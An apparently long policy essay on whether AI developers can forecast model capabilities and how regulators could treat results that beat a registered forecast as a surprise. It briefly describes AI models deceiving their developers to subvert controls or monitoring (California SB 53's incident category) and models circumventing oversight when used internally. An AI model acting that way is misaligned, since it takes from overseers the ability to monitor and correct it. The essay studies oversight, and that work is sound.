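A correct forecast of a score can still mislead people about what the model can do. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems. There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified*, a table of mostly developer-reported scores, lists 80.9% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 80.8% for its successor, Opus 4.6. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)*, which covers a similar test with tasks from January 2026, lists 43.8% for Opus 4.5 and 52.9% for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 therefore gained nine points on the second test after showing no progress on the first. Both models also scored far lower on the second test, so a developer's forecast for one set of software problems may be a poor guide to performance on another.

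A small gain in a benchmark score may also matter a great deal in practice. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were only incrementally better than earlier models, but had crossed "an invisible capability line" beyond which many harder coding problems became solvable. This is one user's impression, but a benchmark forecast could easily miss such a change.

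Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, can be too easy to show how models differ. According to hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, both that model and Opus 4.6 got a perfect score on the 35 challenges Anthropic ran. Yet AI World describes Mythos as a big step forward that reportedly found thousands of severe vulnerabilities in real systems. A developer's forecast of 100% for Mythos would have been correct but would not have indicated any improvement over Opus 4.6.

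### What training, tools and effort add later

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) collected results for about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026. As a measure of what developers could attain, it estimated the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models would beat. For 13-billion-parameter models, that score rose over the period from 3% to 94% on hard competition mathematics and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge.

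Some of this gain may have come from longer pre-training, since models of the same size can differ in pre-training compute. But the attainable score on mathematics also rose among models pre-trained with similar, large amounts of compute. The researchers found that pre-trained models were close to the attainable score on knowledge tests but far below it on mathematics and following instructions. A forecast that ignores post-training is therefore likely to do worst on reasoning, which matters for hacking and AI research.

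Tools and prompts can make as large a difference. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple *scaffold*, the software that lets a model run commands and work through a task in steps. The model solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified. With the best public scaffold and no further training, the same model solved 62.2%. That scaffold used more elaborate prompts, and many such systems also use more computing power per problem.

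Extra attempts can also turn a small forecasting error into a large one. An attacker can usually tell when a break-in has worked, so one success can be enough. If a model breaks into a system on 1% of its attempts, and each attempt is independent, it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts. At 0.5% per attempt, the chance is 39%. A forecast that is off by half a percentage point for one attempt is therefore off by 24 points for a hundred.

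A developer making a forecast before pre-training can account for the post-training and tools it already plans to use, but not for a method that somebody invents six months later.

### How Apollo's forecasts turned out

In February 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published forecasts that Pimpale and colleagues had produced with it. The forecasts cover *agents*, models that carry out tasks over many steps with the help of a scaffold. The team tested six forecasting methods on 38 existing models. The method it chose uses a model's release date to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, then uses an S-shaped curve to convert that rating into a benchmark score.

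When the team tested this method on past results, its typical error was 9.5 percentage points. Predicting scores directly from pre-training compute gave an error of 11.9 points, and using compute to predict the rating, then the rating to predict the score, gave 19.7. Release date predicted scores better than compute did, probably because later models benefit from better methods as well as larger training runs.

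The team made low-effort forecasts for its own simple scaffold and high-effort forecasts for the best public results. It warned that both might be too low because they didn't account for models that use much more computing power while answering.

| Benchmark | Low-effort forecast for January 2026 | High-effort forecast for January 2026 | Scores from around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 76.8% with a simple scaffold; 80.9% as reported by the developer |
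| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 89% on 35 of the 40 challenges |

The high-effort forecast for software was good. It was six points above Opus 4.5's score, and it predicted that the first 90% result would come around March 2026. *SWE-bench Verified* (insidejob, 2026) lists Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9% in April 2026.

The low-effort forecast was much too low. gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 reached 76.8% with little more than a command line, 23 points above the forecast. The model ran on a high reasoning setting, so it probably used more computing power than Apollo had allowed for. Apollo didn't expect simple scaffolds to reach 90% until January 2028, but Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) shows Claude Opus 5 at 97% with a simple scaffold by September 2026. Simple scaffolds therefore passed 90% at least 16 months earlier than forecast.

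Hacking ability also exceeded the forecast. The forecast had looked reasonable in September 2025, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 55% on Cybench, according to TakeOverBench. But Opus 4.5, released that November, scored 89% in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic left out five challenges because of technical constraints, but even if the model had failed all five, its score would have been about 78%, still 12 points above the high-effort forecast. With a ten-point margin, the high-effort forecasts would have triggered a report for hacking but not for software.

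Apollo forecast from public information. A developer would have known about its own advances in reinforcement learning and might have done better. However, the low- and high-effort forecasts for software differed by 33 points, and a developer would face the same uncertainty about how hard outsiders will work to bring out a model's abilities.

### What developers can forecast, from best to worst

A well-resourced developer can predict loss within a fraction of a percent, as Marin did, though even this takes care. Lourie, Cho and colleagues varied how many training settings they tried at each small model size. They found no reliable scaling law with 4 or 16 settings, a visible but imprecise one with 64, and an accurate one with 256.

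An average score over many benchmarks is easier to forecast than a score on a single task, because the errors on separate tasks partly cancel. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) predicted average error over a set of tasks using 20 times less compute than the target run. The relative error of their predictions was 0.05% for one model and 3.6% for another. Individual tasks were much noisier, and Lourie and colleagues (2025) found mostly irregular results on the same tasks. Averages also have the same limitation as OpenAI's capabilities index.

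Developers can forecast a single benchmark score to within a few points if smaller models already do reasonably well on it and the training recipe doesn't change. Knowledge tests are probably the most stable. Zhang and colleagues used models from one period, usually three months, to estimate attainable scores that only 2% of models should beat, then checked the estimates against the next period's models. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models that beat the estimate was within two percentage points of that 2%. Knowledge of dangerous biology might be similarly predictable, though none of the six benchmarks measured it.

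Forecasts of what agents can do after post-training are rough. Apollo's errors ranged from six points to more than twenty over less than a year. On RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, it expected agents to match human experts around December 2026, but its 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

Developers can hardly forecast abilities that no earlier model has shown, or the practical harm that would follow from them. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that no theory yet predicts which tasks larger models will master through scale alone. The best evidence of progress comes from *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, which reports an experiment with 30 small models with the same design but different random starts. The models formed an internal structure before they learned to continue repeated patterns, and that structure predicted when each would gain the ability,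 with a median warning of about 15% of the training run. A developer could use a signal like this to raise its forecast during training, but would first have to know which internal structure comes before the dangerous ability.

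## What safety policies and laws ask developers to predict

An external trigger needs a forecast that the developer wrote down before the result came in. METR's survey of twelve companies' safety policies, in its December 2025 version, lists nine elements that most of the policies share, such as capability thresholds, dangerous-capability tests and conditions for halting development. Forecasting a model's abilities is not one of the nine. Some policies and laws do call for predictions, but the predictions concern four different things:

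- how capable a particular model will be
- when the developer will have a model above a given threshold
- whether a model will stay below a threshold until the next round of tests
- how much compute a planned training run will use

Only a prediction about a particular model can serve directly as a baseline. Regulators can sometimes turn other predictions into a baseline, but they lose information when they do.

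### How capable a particular model will be

OpenAI has promised the most forecasting. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) came out nine months after the GPT-4 report, in which the company pledged to register performance predictions. The framework sorted models into four risk levels (low, medium, high and critical) in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons. OpenAI promised to tighten security and hold back deployment "if we reach (or are forecasted to reach)" high risk, and made a similar promise to restrict development at critical risk. A dedicated team would forecast changes in risk levels and report every month to an internal advisory group, the company's leadership and its board.

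In an imagined case in the document, the team discovers a much better way of prompting a model, updates its scaling estimates, and projects that cybersecurity risk will reach the critical level within six months, once a new model finishes training. The advisory group and the chief executive accept the forecast. OpenAI then stops training that model until it has safeguards that bring the risk down to high, and it strengthens security against theft.

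OpenAI acts in this scenario because it expects danger, whether or not that expectation is new. It set no consequence for a result that differed from the forecast unless the model entered a new risk level. The outside auditors it promised would have checked the test results and safeguards, not the forecasts. But monthly reports containing forecasts would have been dated records that a government could have asked to see.

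The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, includes less forecasting than the first. It drops the monthly report and the rule that OpenAI would test whenever *effective compute* (training compute adjusted for better methods) more than doubled. OpenAI will apply the framework to an unfinished model if "justified by our forecasts and threat models", and models "forecasted to reach Critical capability" need extra safeguards during development. For the lower High threshold, OpenAI promises only to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross it.

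The second version of the framework also covers "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability" (a distilled model is a smaller one that learns to imitate a larger one). OpenAI tests such a model and sends the results to its internal advisory group. It didn't define what increase it would expect or how large a "significant" one is, so its staff must judge each case. The clause doesn't affect new frontier models that OpenAI plans to release, because the company tests all of those anyway.

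By December 2025 OpenAI was planning as though every new model could pose a high risk, according to a short Bloomberg item, *OpenAI* (Coulton, 2025). This is sensible for safety planning because safeguards are ready early, but the assumption is nearly useless as a baseline for surprise. A model that turns out to be High never exceeds it, however far the model outperforms what the researchers privately expected.

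*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) states that on 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra, then unreleased, might have critical cyber capabilities. The company told the public eleven days later. It based this judgment on preliminary evidence from a model already in development, and it published no earlier forecast to compare the judgment with. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company is now rewriting its safety framework, partly because it had underestimated another unreleased model.

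OpenAI published the next set of rules, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, on 28 September 2026. It says that "structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. The documentation covers alignment training, the isolation of the model from other systems, and live monitoring, according to 卜's Chinese news report on the guidelines, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A member of another team looks for flaws in the argument and gives an independent view of the risk in a dissent report. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run.

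The argument depends on a forecast of the model's abilities, though none of the items in that account is one. A team that claims its isolation will hold must assume something about how well the model can hack. The guidelines also require a plan for pausing all affected training if a new problem, such as a security flaw, could undermine the safety case. A model that hacks much better than the team assumed would presumably count as such a problem. If OpenAI recorded the assumed ability as a score, it would have a capability forecast with a consequence attached, though only an internal one. The company's oversight committee would have access to the safety case, and auditors would have enough access to check it.

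### When a developer will reach the next threshold

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, comes closer than any American law to requiring a forecast of dangerous capabilities. The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its Measure 4.1, which METR quotes, signatories define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model has not reached. The Code also commits them to estimate when they "reasonably foresee" having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution and can draw on forecasts made jointly with other companies, but they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

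Suppose a developer estimates in January that there is a 10% chance one of its models will reach the next cybersecurity tier by June and a 50% chance by December. If a model reaches that tier in April, the regulator has good reason to ask what happened. The developer may have started a large training run earlier than planned, and the model could be as capable as the developer expected. The date depends on both the company's schedule and the model's ability, so without knowing about the run, the regulator can't tell which one explains the early result.

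The tiers are also broad. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May to show how its practices fit the new laws. The framework has three tiers for cyber offence. A Tier 2 model can, for instance, automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". A Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given a general goal. If a developer forecast that a model would score 40% on a set of hacking exercises and it scored 65%, the model could still be well inside Tier 2, and the estimated date for Tier 3 would be no less accurate than before.

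OpenAI's document serves as the public summary of its framework under the Code. It gives no date for any tier. The estimates may be in the full version, which signatories must give to the EU's AI Office, the body that supervises these models.

A template policy by METR avoids the scheduling problem. A company that adopted it would fit scaling laws and use them to predict how much training compute it would take for its models to cross each threshold. If the company calculated that a model would cross a threshold at 4 × 10²⁶ operations, and its next run would use 2 × 10²⁶, it would in effect predict that the next model will stay below the threshold. If that model crossed it anyway, the forecast would be wrong whatever the date. The scaling laws are the weak point, because they predict dangerous abilities worst. METR warns in the template that simple benchmarks are only an approximate proxy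 for risky capabilities.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in force since 8 July, has a threshold for AI systems that automate AI research, and part of it compares progress with the company's own expectation. A model can meet the threshold by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold can also be met by a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. For the acceleration to count, Anthropic must "observe or expect" general AI capabilities advancing at twice "the rate we'd expect", and also at twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. Automated research must also plausibly be a substantial cause.

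Anthropic defines doubling as two years of normal progress in one. In its example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Two such years would give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so the threshold is that gain in one year. If Anthropic expected a ninefold gain but had once sustained a twelvefold one, the threshold would be a 144-fold gain (12 × 12).

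This rule defines surprise by a margin set in advance. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to publish reports that at least one independent party has reviewed. But the rule concerns the overall pace of progress, so a model that suddenly became good at designing pathogens would not trigger it. The threshold also doesn't include a figure for the rate Anthropic expects. Because progress must be double both the expected and historical rates, Anthropic would make the threshold harder to reach if it raised its expectation above the historical rate.

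### Whether a model will stay below the threshold until the next test

A developer that tests its models at intervals assumes that none of them will become dangerous between tests. Anthropic has needed this assumption since the first version of its policy, from September 2023. In that version, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. To keep that commitment, it had to know in advance that its models were nearing that level.

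Anthropic tested its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. It also aimed for a *safety buffer*, so that its tests would give a warning before a model became dangerous. In theory, a model that passed could be scaled up about sixfold in effective compute before it reached the danger level, and the next test would come before then, after a fourfold increase. This works only if ability grows with compute roughly as the company expects.

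Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* made the forecast more explicit from October 2024. As part of each full assessment, staff would make "informal forecasts" of whether further training and elicitation would improve the test results before the next round. A model could go ahead under the existing safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away from the existing Capability Thresholds". The policy also lengthened the three-month interval to six months. These forecasts come close to what a baseline requires because they concern a particular model's test results. However, they start from a model that already exists, and Anthropic didn't require staff to quantify them.

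Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels", or CCLs. Under the February 2025 version, the company runs early-warning tests with an alert threshold that "flags when a CCL may be reached before the evaluations are run again". In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for one cybersecurity CCL but not the CCL itself, and that a later revision of the model might reach it within months. The company thus published a warning about a future model, but did not predict a score.

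Test intervals determine how long each of these assumptions has to hold. In 2023, OpenAI's interval was a doubling of effective compute and Anthropic's was a fourfold increase. Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, aimed for a sixfold increase. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, it takes 12 × ln *n* / ln 9 months to grow *n*-fold. That gives a little under four months for OpenAI, seven and a half for Anthropic and almost ten for Google DeepMind. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also added three-month checks for progress in fine-tuning, which shortened the time between tests.

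SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, preferred OpenAI's interval in its comments on the 2023 framework. It cited research in which in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. It argued that another ability might change the risk over a threefold increase or less, and that a company that tests only after a fourfold increase could miss it. OpenAI has since dropped its fixed interval and tests each covered model before deployment.

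This kind of prediction sets only an upper limit, which is a problem for an outside alarm. Suppose the danger level is a score of 80%, a model scores 30%, and the developer predicts that it will still be below 80% at the next test. If the model then scores 75%, the prediction was correct, even though the score more than doubled and the developer may not know why. A regulator that measured surprise against the danger level would not be alerted to the jump.

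The 2024 Seoul commitments are looser still. Companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to assess whether a model had breached them, "including monitoring how close a model or system is to such a breach". They separately promised to assess risks before and during training, which Belfield takes to imply a forecast, but they did not promise to write one.

### How much compute a planned run will use

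Governments have had more success getting developers to give notice of compute. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the US government about "any ongoing or planned activities" to train models above the reporting threshold. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports that would include training planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department finalized the rule.

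Under that scheme, the government would have received the plan before training and the test results afterwards, but not what the developer expected the plan to produce. Officials could have made their own forecast from the compute figure, but they still would not have known whether a result that surprised them had also surprised the developer.

EU law still requires advance notice of compute. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, or of when "it becomes known that it will be met". A company that has booked the chips for a large run usually knows this before the run begins. The notice would help a regulator interpret a surprise, though it can't serve as a baseline for capability. A model that beats its forecast is less puzzling if its developer used twice the planned compute.

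### Who receives the prediction, and what happens if it is wrong

The table covers the texts that call for some prediction. The last column concerns a result that is higher, or arrives sooner, than predicted.

| Text | What the developer predicts | Who receives it | Public? | If the prediction is too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | A model's risk level | Advisory group, leadership and board | No | New safeguards only if the model enters a higher level |
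| OpenAI, April 2025 | Whether a model will reach Critical | People inside the company | No | Internal tests for "unexpectedly" capable updates |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Whether test results will improve before the next round | Executives and board | At most in summary | New safeguards only if the model crosses a threshold |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The pace of AI progress | People inside the company | No figure in the threshold | Outside review if the pace doubles and automation is a plausible cause |
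| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Whether a model may reach a critical level before the next test | People inside the company | Sometimes, in model cards | A response plan |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | How close a model is to a threshold | Trusted actors, such as home governments | In part | Nothing specific |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | When a model will exceed the highest tier reached | EU AI Office | At most in summary | Nothing specific |
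| EU AI Act, Article 52 | That a run will pass 10²⁵ operations | European Commission | The Commission lists the models | Not applicable |
| Executive Order 14110, 2023 to 2025 | Planned training runs | US government | No | Not applicable |

The second premise, that developers record capability forecasts in advance, is therefore only partly true. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written forecasting into their procedures, so some record probably exists. But most of the predictions concern broad levels of risk, and the companies keep predictions about specific models internal. No document in the table combines a numerical forecast for a particular model, an outside recipient and a duty to report when the model exceeds the forecast. The EU Code already provides an outside recipient, the AI Office, which would have most of a baseline if it asked signatories to add an expected test score to each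 estimated date.

The Code also has a mechanism for responding to changes in capability that doesn't use a forecast. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each covered model and update it when they have reason to think their case for accepting the risk no longer holds. OpenAI gives the example of a model whose capabilities "materially change through further post-training", and says it will check every six months whether its most capable models need a new report. The baseline here is the last report, which is easier to administer because both sides already have it. But a large improvement would require an update even if the developer had planned it, and a new model that surprised its developer would only get its own first report, which would not mention the surprise.

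Anthropic has moved towards describing present risks. Since version 3.0 of its policy, in February 2026, it has published Risk Reports on its models as they stand at the time of publication. The first evaluates risk "in light of what we know" about the systems' capabilities and safeguards, in the words of its introduction. Since April, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees it from outside the management, has received regular briefings and can request an external review of these reports, according to Anthropic's log of policy changes. If Anthropic made a sealed forecast, the trust would be a natural body to hold it.

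OpenAI may soon give outsiders data for making their own forecasts. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company has decided to publish how its models' *perplexity* has changed over time. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 2.3 corresponds to a perplexity of about 10, as if the model were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. OpenAI wants to use it alongside other tests to judge when a model reaches a shared threshold. An outsider could extend the published curve and check whether the next model falls on it. This check could detect surprises in the quantity developers already predict best, but it would reveal little about hacking or biology capabilities.

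### Whether an unexpected capability is a reportable incident

Developers must report certain incidents under the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act will add a similar duty in January 2027. A separate trigger might be unnecessary if these laws already covered unexpected capabilities. But in the example of the developer that forecast 40% on the hacking exercises and got 65%, nobody has misused the model, and it has not escaped or attacked anything.

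A test score is not a "serious incident" under the AI Act. The definition requires an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for reporting such incidents and serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights.

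California's law comes nearer. SB 53, in force since January 2026, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", which developers must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Three of them require harm:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury

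The remaining kind does not require that anyone be hurt. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. California's legislators therefore required some reports before any injury occurs, but they based this requirement on a model's conduct rather than its ability, so a developer would not have to report the 65% score.

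New York's legislature passed a broader list of incidents in June 2025. It included a model acting without a user's request, or a critical failure of the developer's controls, if the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Lawmakers later brought the act closer to California's, adopting the term "critical safety incident" and a 72-hour reporting deadline. Even under the broader list, a high test score would not have been an incident, because the model did only what the testers told it to.

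Safety policies and laws cover unreleased models unevenly. The AI Act applies mainly to models placed on the EU market. The Commission counts a model's life from the start of its large pre-training run, so a developer preparing a release has duties before the release date. But a model that a company keeps for its own use may fall outside the Act. OpenAI says its framework covers models deployed externally, and "in some cases internally" where a model might circumvent oversight.

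SB 53 goes further and covers unreleased models, because it defines a frontier model by training compute. An unreleased model that deceived its developer in the way the law describes would therefore be reportable. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are the most likely way for an American authority to learn of a surprising capability before release. But the developer decides whether the capability affects catastrophic risk, and it can file an accurate summary without mentioning that it had expected a much weaker model.

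OpenAI has asked Congress to go beyond the state laws. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calls for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation". Such a law could require a report when a model crosses a fixed level of ability, whether or not it caused harm. Congress would need to set that level below 65%, or also require developers to file their forecasts, to catch the developer whose model scored 65% against a forecast of 40%.

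## When a result counts as a surprise

The developer that forecast 40% on the hacking exercises agreed with the government on a margin of ten percentage points, but nothing so far justifies ten rather than five or twenty. A ten-point miss is very unusual for a developer whose forecasts usually land within two points, but routine for one that is often off by fifteen. The margin should depend on how uncertain the developer was, so each forecast has to include a statement of its uncertainty.

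### The definition

To serve as a baseline, a forecast must give the chance of every possible score (a *probability distribution*) or at least an upper bound with a stated probability, such as a 99% chance that the score will be 52% or lower. A result is a surprise if the forecast put the chance of a score that high or higher below a small threshold, which a regulator might set at 1%.

*Bayesian threshold selection for extremal models using measures of surprise* (2013) describes the *p-value*, the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, as a natural measure of surprise. Forecasters rarely know every number in their formula, such as the slope of a scaling law, so a version that the statistician George Box proposed in 1980 averages over what they believed about those numbers before they saw the data. This suits a registered forecast, because the developer writes its beliefs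 down first. According to the paper, Box's version can work badly when people state those beliefs poorly, and an alarm built on a careless forecast would have the same weakness.

Suppose the developer's forecast for the hacking exercises is a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 5. The developer then sees about a two-thirds chance of a score between 35 and 45. The top 1% of a bell curve starts 2.326 standard deviations above the mean, which puts the alarm at

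40 + 2.326 × 5 = 51.6

If the developer is less sure and gives a standard deviation of 10, the alarm threshold moves to 63.3. The table shows the chance of reaching three possible scores under each forecast.

| Score | Chance of that score or higher, standard deviation 5 | Chance of that score or higher, standard deviation 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 47% | 8% | 24% |
| 58% | 0.02% | 3.6% |
| 65% | 0.00003% | 0.6% |

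The developer must report a score of 58% under the first forecast but not under the second, although both have the same mean. Either spread could be honest. The Allen Institute's benchmark predictions missed by about four points on average, which is what a standard deviation of 5 would produce. Apollo's forecasts for agents had a typical error of 9.5 points in tests on past results, which is closer to 10. (A developer could also widen its forecast on purpose to avoid reporting.)

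A forecast range needs a stated probability to show how surprising a result is. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 public forecast that put most of its probability on a best score between 5% and 20% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022. "Most" could mean 55% or 95%, so we can't tell from the range whether a score of 30% would have been mildly unexpected or nearly impossible. Researchers have methods for producing ranges with stated probabilities. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) uses results from some models in a family, such as those with fewer than 8 billion parameters, to calculate a prediction interval for an untested model. Earlier work of this kind gave only single-number predictions.

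The forecast also has to allow for luck in the test itself. If a model has a 40% chance of solving each of 100 separate exercises, its score will vary with a standard deviation of 4.9 points, even if the developer predicted its ability perfectly. Adding an equal amount of uncertainty about the ability gives a combined standard deviation of about 7 and moves the alarm to 56.3. Indexes that combine many benchmarks have this problem too. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7, with a 90% interval from 159.0 to 164.9. The width of that interval equals about five months of progress at the recent pace.

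A bell curve doesn't suit every test. Where models already score close to the maximum, the score that would trigger the alarm can exceed 100%, so the developer and regulator need a harder test. For an ability that only some training runs produce, the developer should file separate probabilities for a high and a low score. If it gave a high score a 30% chance, then a high score isn't a surprise.

A surprise shows that the forecast failed, but not why. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) notes that statisticians value measures of how improbable the data are under a model because they can use them to reject the model without having a specific alternative. An unexpectedly high score of 58% might mean that the AI model made a real leap, that the exercises had leaked into the training data, or that the testers worked harder than the forecast assumed. Someone has to investigate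 the cause before anyone knows whether the surprise matters.

### How often the alarm would be false

A 1% chance seems strict until the developer has many forecasts. With 20 independent measures, and a forecast that is right about every one of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

The regulator could bring the total chance of a false alarm back to about 1% by requiring a chance below 0.05% on each measure. In the example, that raises the alarm threshold from 51.6% to 56.5%, so the developer would still report a score of 58% but not one of 54%. Scores on related tests also tend to rise and fall together. In the extreme case, where all 20 measures move as one and each keeps its 1% threshold, the chance of any false alarm falls to 1%, but all 20 alarms then go off at once. Whether or not scores move together, if developers between them finished 20 models a year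 and tested each on 20 measures at the 1% threshold, a government should expect about four false alarms a year.

All of this assumes that outcomes a developer gives a 1% chance happen about 1% of the time. People are bad at making such forecasts. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviewed experiments in which people gave ranges meant to contain the true value 98% of the time. Between 20% and 50% of the true values fell outside those ranges, instead of 2%. In one experiment, 42% fell outside even though the forecasters had detailed historical data for every question. *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise* (Moore and Schatz, 2020) links this excessive certainty to greater surprise afterwards.

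If the developer states a standard deviation of 5 for its forecast errors but the actual figure is 10, the alarm at 51.6 will go off by chance 12% of the time. With 20 independent measures, the chance of at least one false alarm is 93%. Officials who receive false alarms this often will soon stop reading the reports closely.

Several findings in the review are relevant to how developers could improve their forecasts. Some weather forecasters, who make probability forecasts every day and soon learn the outcome, gave ranges that were about right, though another group did poorly. In a simulated factory exercise, 32% of results fell outside people's ranges when they forecast three simulated days ahead, compared with 7% when they forecast one day ahead. Developers' conditions are less favorable in both respects, because they train a large model only a few times a year and would file their forecasts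 months before the result.

Having an AI model make the forecasts would not fix this yet. *QuantSightBench* (2026) asked models for ranges that should contain the true number 90% of the time, and none reached 90%, though newer models did better. Once a developer has enough past forecasts to measure its errors, basing the spread on those errors is safer than basing it on the developer's confidence.

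### Early and high are different surprises

A result can be a surprise in level, when a model scores higher than its forecast allowed, or in timing, when someone reaches a given ability sooner than expected. Suppose the developer's scores on the hacking exercises have been rising by three points a month. A model that scores 58% when the forecast was 40% is six months ahead. But if that model also finished training six months late, its score is about what the trend implied for that date, so the surprise is in level only. If the developer instead starts a run early and the model scores 41%, close to its forecast, the surprise is in timing only, but it may still catch a government unprepared.

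Governments preparing defences care mostly about timing, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated how early Claude Mythos Preview's capabilities arrived. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compared the model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval three to thirteen months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval one to five months). If a rule had required a report for anything more than six months early, Mythos Preview would have qualified on the best estimate, though its lead could plausibly have been only three months. Several of the benchmarks that people first used to compare the two models were nearly saturated, which hid much of the difference between them.

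Whether a result counts as a surprise also depends on the trend used to set expectations. Epoch AI's general index has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. A model seven points above expectation is six months early by the faster trend and fourteen months early by the slower one. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a near doubling in the index's growth rate to April 2024. Anyone who kept extending the older trend after that would have been surprised repeatedly by the same change.

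Mowshowitz describes a related dispute in *Claude Mythos #3*. The writer Ramez Naam calculated that Mythos broke the trend for Anthropic's models but was not an acceleration once other companies' models were included. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether the analysis was meaningful. If Naam is right, whether Mythos was a surprise depends on which models are in the baseline, so any rule about timing also needs a specified baseline.

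The small-model experiments in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* give an example of a properly tested timing forecast. The paper fixed a rule in advance, predicting that a model would become able to continue repeated patterns 825 to 1,125 training steps after an early internal structure reached a set strength. The rule was right for 10 of 10 runs with a new model design and 9 of 10 with a new artificial language. The paper also measured false alarms in runs built so that the ability could never appear. In a language where the early structure was useful for another purpose, a warning based on the structure alone went off in all ten such runs. A warning that also required an early change in the model's behaviour gave no false alarms in that language, or in ten such runs with a simpler one. That is encouraging, but a warning with a true false-alarm rate of 10% would still give no false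 alarms in 20 runs about one time in eight, and confirming a rate of 1% would take hundreds of runs.

### When the plan changes during training

A forecast made before training assumes a particular training plan. Suppose the developer forecast a score of 40% on the hacking exercises, then trained the model with three times the planned compute. If the model scores 58%, the developer can fairly say that the forecast was for a smaller run.

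The developer can fix this by registering its formula along with the number. If the formula adds 12 points when compute triples, the forecast rises from 40% to 52% and the alarm threshold rises to 63.6%. The adjusted forecast gave a score of at least 58% about a 12% chance, so the developer seems to understand its model. But if the government was preparing for 40%, it is still unprepared. It needed to know about the extra compute when the developer decided to use it, and a duty to report large changes of plan would help it more than a test score months later.

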